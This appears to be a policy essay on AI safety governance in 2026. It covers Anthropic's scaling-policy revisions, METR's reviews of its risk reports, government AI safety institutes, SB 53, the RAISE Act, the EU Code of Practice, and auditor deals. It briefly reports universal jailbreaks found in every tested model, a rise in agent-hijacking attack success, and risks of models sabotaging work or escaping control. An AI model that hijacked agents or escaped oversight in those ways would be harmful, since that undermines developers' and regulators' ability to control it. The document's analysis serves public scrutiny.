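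Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some of the changes increased outside scrutiny. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in the public version. But the July revision also reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic now has to share fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

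The most important revisions concern the threshold for automating AI research and development. In version 3.0, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under the July version, the threshold would be crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" that the pace of progress had doubled, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the pace would square the yearly growth factor of "effective scale", a measure combining computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If effective scale would normally grow 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace.

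In July Anthropic also ruled out treating the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it by the same amount, leaving the overall pace constant. It said that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and that this had been hard to define.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expects any leading developer to change a threshold or find another way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold has technically been crossed. He would prefer them to honor the thresholds in both cases. The next Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after the July revision took effect. Anthropic was open about the change. The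 contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a section on it near the front.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

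The August report made some admissions that a company concerned only with its image might have avoided. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. The gap weakens the claim that the policy had secured reliable protection against chemical and biological weapons, but the public learned of it from a document that version 3.0 required.

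Anthropic was less open about how close it was to its own threshold. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report, whose central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible but omitted how narrow the margin was.

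In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how Anthropic presented the uncertainty, and does not show that Anthropic concealed a crossing.

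METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic on the same day. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports its main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding to general readers within hours. Anthropic had made outside criticism more likely by letting METR see extensive internal data.

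METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the information would speed up a dangerous race, withholding it protects the public. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so the stated reason cannot show whether the company was managing public or institutional risk. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, so readers could see the limits of the public evidence.

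Anthropic has had even more control over other reviews. It had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Version 3.4 promises more independence in formal external reviews, where only confidentiality obligations may restrict what reviewers publish. This is close to the non-interference promise on which SaferAI had scored every company 0%. However, the policy requires such a review only when a significantly redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

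### The threshold declaration

On November 10, five days after METR's assessments, Anthropic declared that it had met the acceleration part of the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The declaration appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. US law can make a company liable to investors for misleading omissions in a prospectus, so Anthropic may have made the disclosure partly to avoid liability.

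Zinner also traced changes to the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a public report on the model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it removed from the filing a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The system card and the filing are compatible, since the card's statement concerns a single model and the filing's concerns the pace of research.

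The declaration partly supports the argument for version 3.0. Under the previous policy, a similar finding could have required safeguards that Anthropic thought it might be unable to build alone. Without that requirement, Anthropic made the declaration based on a forecast, before it was clear whether its current models had crossed the threshold. But METR had just published its findings, and Mowshowitz quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company had already crossed it. Pressure from an informed outsider may have mattered as much as the removal of the requirement.

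It is less clear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. The company's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development and externally reviewed reports on its progress. The remaining promises to delay depend on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the threshold, and a declaration about the pace of research does not identify one.

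Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one part of the plan, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, on October 6, almost three months early. The goal was to match or exceed the combined findings of participants in its bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses. A nonbinding goal can evidently lead to useful work, but Anthropic had chosen one it expected to be achievable and judged the result itself.

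### When safety costs money

Decisions to give up revenue or a commercial lead are stronger evidence than goals a company expected to reach. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead "at many points" to follow its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the pause in releasing advanced models that Eadicicco reported on November 30 is a public example. Anthropic decided on that pause nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, so something other than a formal promise can lead a company to hold back a model.

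OpenAI also made sacrifices by delaying Astra. However, lists of such decisions are a poor way to compare OpenAI or Google DeepMind with Anthropic, because a company that publicizes its sacrifices will seem to have made more of them. The comparison would be fairer if outsiders assessed every company in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early attempt at this, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

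Amodei acknowledges a problem with relying on reputation in this way. A company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices when it is ahead of them, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. The Race to the Top therefore gives a company a public-spirited reason to build more powerful models sooner, which may increase the risk its safeguards are supposed to reduce. Amodei now argues that the industry needs to slow down and that legislation should limit its speed.

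## Government AI safety institutes and the laws that adopt the frameworks

Rothstein and colleagues wrote about public regulators, but the British and American AI safety institutes do not regulate anyone. An institute that cannot block a release is unlikely to get much of the blame for a dangerous model. Its institutional risks are that companies stop sharing their models, politicians withdraw their support, or experts lose confidence in its tests. The European Commission's AI Office is closer to the regulators in the theory because it can demand information and fine companies.

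### Two institutes without regulatory power

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute studies safeguards and tests advanced models for dangers such as helping users with weapons or cyberattacks. Parliament did not give it legal powers, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Several promised access at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet let the institute test models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, argued in 2024 that the safety institute needed legal powers to get access to models and block unsafe releases.

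The US Commerce Department created its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time, following an executive order from President Joe Biden. The institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major models before and after release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. In June 2026, OpenAI also agreed to let the government review its models before release under an executive order from President Donald Trump, but the order is voluntary, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

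The American center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. This gives the center good reason to worry about its political support.

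### What the new names changed

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The department that tests Anthropic's models also wants the company's help, which gives it a reason to avoid a public dispute.

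The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the department told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. The department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so an organization that tests American companies now had to defend them as well. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

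Dropping bias and free speech, which were politically contentious topics, made both bodies safer from political attack. But an institute with limited staff could also choose to focus on weapons and cyberattacks because they might kill the most people. The British institute still studied some politically sensitive subjects. In December 2025, its researchers and their colleagues published a study of political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants, which found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

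### What the institutes published and withheld

The British institute has published results that developers would not welcome. In May 2024 it reported that five publicly available models were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. It also reported progress, as its testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

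However, it identified the five models in 2024 only by colors and did not name the two in the 2025 comparison. Developers may grant access only if their models stay anonymous, and without access the institute would find fewer problems. But anonymity also prevents customers from avoiding a weak model and protects its developer's reputation. The institute has sometimes named models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it tested in late 2024.

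It also provides much of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which points out major gaps in companies' frameworks. This criticism is only weak evidence of the institute's independence, because the writers had full discretion over the report's content.

The American center's evaluations changed with its political position. In January 2025, under its original name, it reported that new attacks had raised the success rate for hijacking a Claude-based AI agent from 11% to 81%. After the renaming, its most prominent public evaluation judged models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding may well be right, but it was also politically convenient for Lutnick.

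Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays an account from unnamed people that the administration told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. ABC News confirmed in November that publication had ceased and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told ABC News that center staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

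If these accounts are accurate, the center's political superiors imposed its silence and it had little power to refuse, so it did not choose silence to protect itself. Secrecy may protect the public when a report would help attackers, but it also spares the government from explaining why it allowed a dangerous model onto the market. OpenAI urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which complicates the view that companies simply want weak oversight. Still, a company can benefit from a respected government tester, because a good result from one is more convincing than the company's own assurances.

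The administration has also kept its testing rules private, so outsiders cannot check whether it follows them. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to produce key documents.

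Nothing similar has emerged about the British institute. But no outside auditor appears to have compared what either institute found with what it published, so nobody can say how often either has held back a result to protect itself.

### The European Commission can compel and fine

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its full enforcement powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

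These powers create the exposure that Rothstein and colleagues described. If a model caused a disaster in Europe, an inquiry could ask why the AI Office had not evaluated it or taken it off the market. The office could reply that the law requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to guarantee safety, and show that it had reviewed the company's paperwork. It therefore has an institutional reason to want thorough documents even when it learns little from them about the danger. Its enforcement powers are too new for anyone to know whether the office will act this way.

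### How voluntary frameworks became legal duties

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its main duties begin in January 2027. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties, and a company that does not sign must show another way of meeting them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed.

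| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must disclose | Its framework, plus a report with each new model | Its framework and similar safety information | Full framework and model reports to the AI Office; public summaries where needed to manage the risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
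| Examples of a breach | Missing or false disclosures, unreported incidents, failure to follow its own framework | Missing reports or false statements | Failure to manage systemic risks, misleading information, refusal of access |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must explain how it defines capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer, not the state, chooses the thresholds and writes the rules, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks them. The developer can weaken a rule if it publishes the new version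 and its reasons within 30 days.

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A loss in share value does not count as property damage, so the law's measure of public harm excludes losses to the company's investors.

New York's legislature originally went further. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The final law mainly regulates what companies disclose, while a company could have violated the original prohibition even if all its documentation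 was in order.

The EU Code requires more detail about the risk itself. Signatories must define measurable tiers of systemic risk and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, although they can define the tiers by what a model can do. They must also assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months earlier, so in this case the Code brought back a public risk that a company had stopped tracking under its own framework.

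### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It explains how the company assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that sabotage its work or escape its control. It sorts model capabilities into tiers and describes how Anthropic protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go beyond legal requirements or differ from them.

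California can penalize Anthropic for failing to follow the compliance framework. The voluntary policy contains more ambitious material, such as recommendations for the whole industry, conditional promises to delay, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to request an outside review. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only there, it mainly risks its reputation. SB 53 still gives the voluntary policy some legal weight by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

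The predicted spiral would produce this division. SB 53 penalizes companies that break their safety promises but sets few minimum standards for those promises. Suppose a company promises to test its models every two months and finishes one test three weeks late. Under a voluntary policy, it can explain the delay in its next report. Under SB 53, the delay could cost it up to $1 million, so its lawyers would probably advise it to promise "regular" testing instead.

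A more favorable explanation is that if Anthropic had used a single document for both purposes, its lawyers might have removed every goal it could not guarantee. Two documents let the company keep ambitious goals public while giving the state something it can enforce. Readers could test these explanations by tracking whether firm promises move from the voluntary policy into the compliance framework, or the other way. No published study appears to have done this, so the claim that the new laws have made companies' documents more defensive remains a prediction.

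### Whether the law can make public harm costly

Legal duties can also bring a company's interests closer to the public's. SB 53 requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, which makes failures harder to hide and companies more likely to be blamed for them. This improves on a voluntary framework, under which a company may never have to disclose a failure.

The penalties do less to close the gap between the company's losses and the public's. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, but California's maximum for a single violation would still be $1 million, one-thousandth of the minimum property damage the state treats as catastrophic. The EU limit is high enough to affect a company's decisions, but it rises with turnover, not with the number of people hurt. Lawsuits under ordinary liability law would tie the company's costs more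 closely to the harm, but victims would have to trace that harm to a particular model.

Liability does not always make companies evasive. It may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research, although the law that imposes this liability protects people who buy the company's shares.

### Who audits the companies

In the United States, the federal government has relied on promises instead. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Each company promised to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works,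 use an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies later agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company only "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January.

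Each company chooses its own auditor. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). This goes further than checking that staff followed a procedure, but a control can operate as intended and still be too weak for the danger. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the quoted commitments do not require anything to be published.

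What the public learns will therefore depend on private contracts, whose terms have varied widely. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. In November OpenAI agreed to host staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes better terms for Apollo. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

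Under the same agreement, Apollo can publish information from its conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule could keep false rumors out of a safety report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that would embarrass it most. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay can protect the public while a dangerous weakness remains open, but it also gives the company time to prepare its defense.

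Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

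Anthropic has given METR employee-like access and says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic set them and chose the evaluators.

The evaluators have institutional risks too. They may lose access to a company if they embarrass it, or lose the public's trust if they are too gentle. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it depends less on either one, though it still needs companies to invite it in. Goodfire's work for OpenAI mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor. Evaluators can also face political attacks. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics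 have accused some of them of close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have funded and staffed much of the work on AI risk.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators so that they would depend less on the companies they assess. Commercial auditors also want accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors, but her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain if companies had to buy them.
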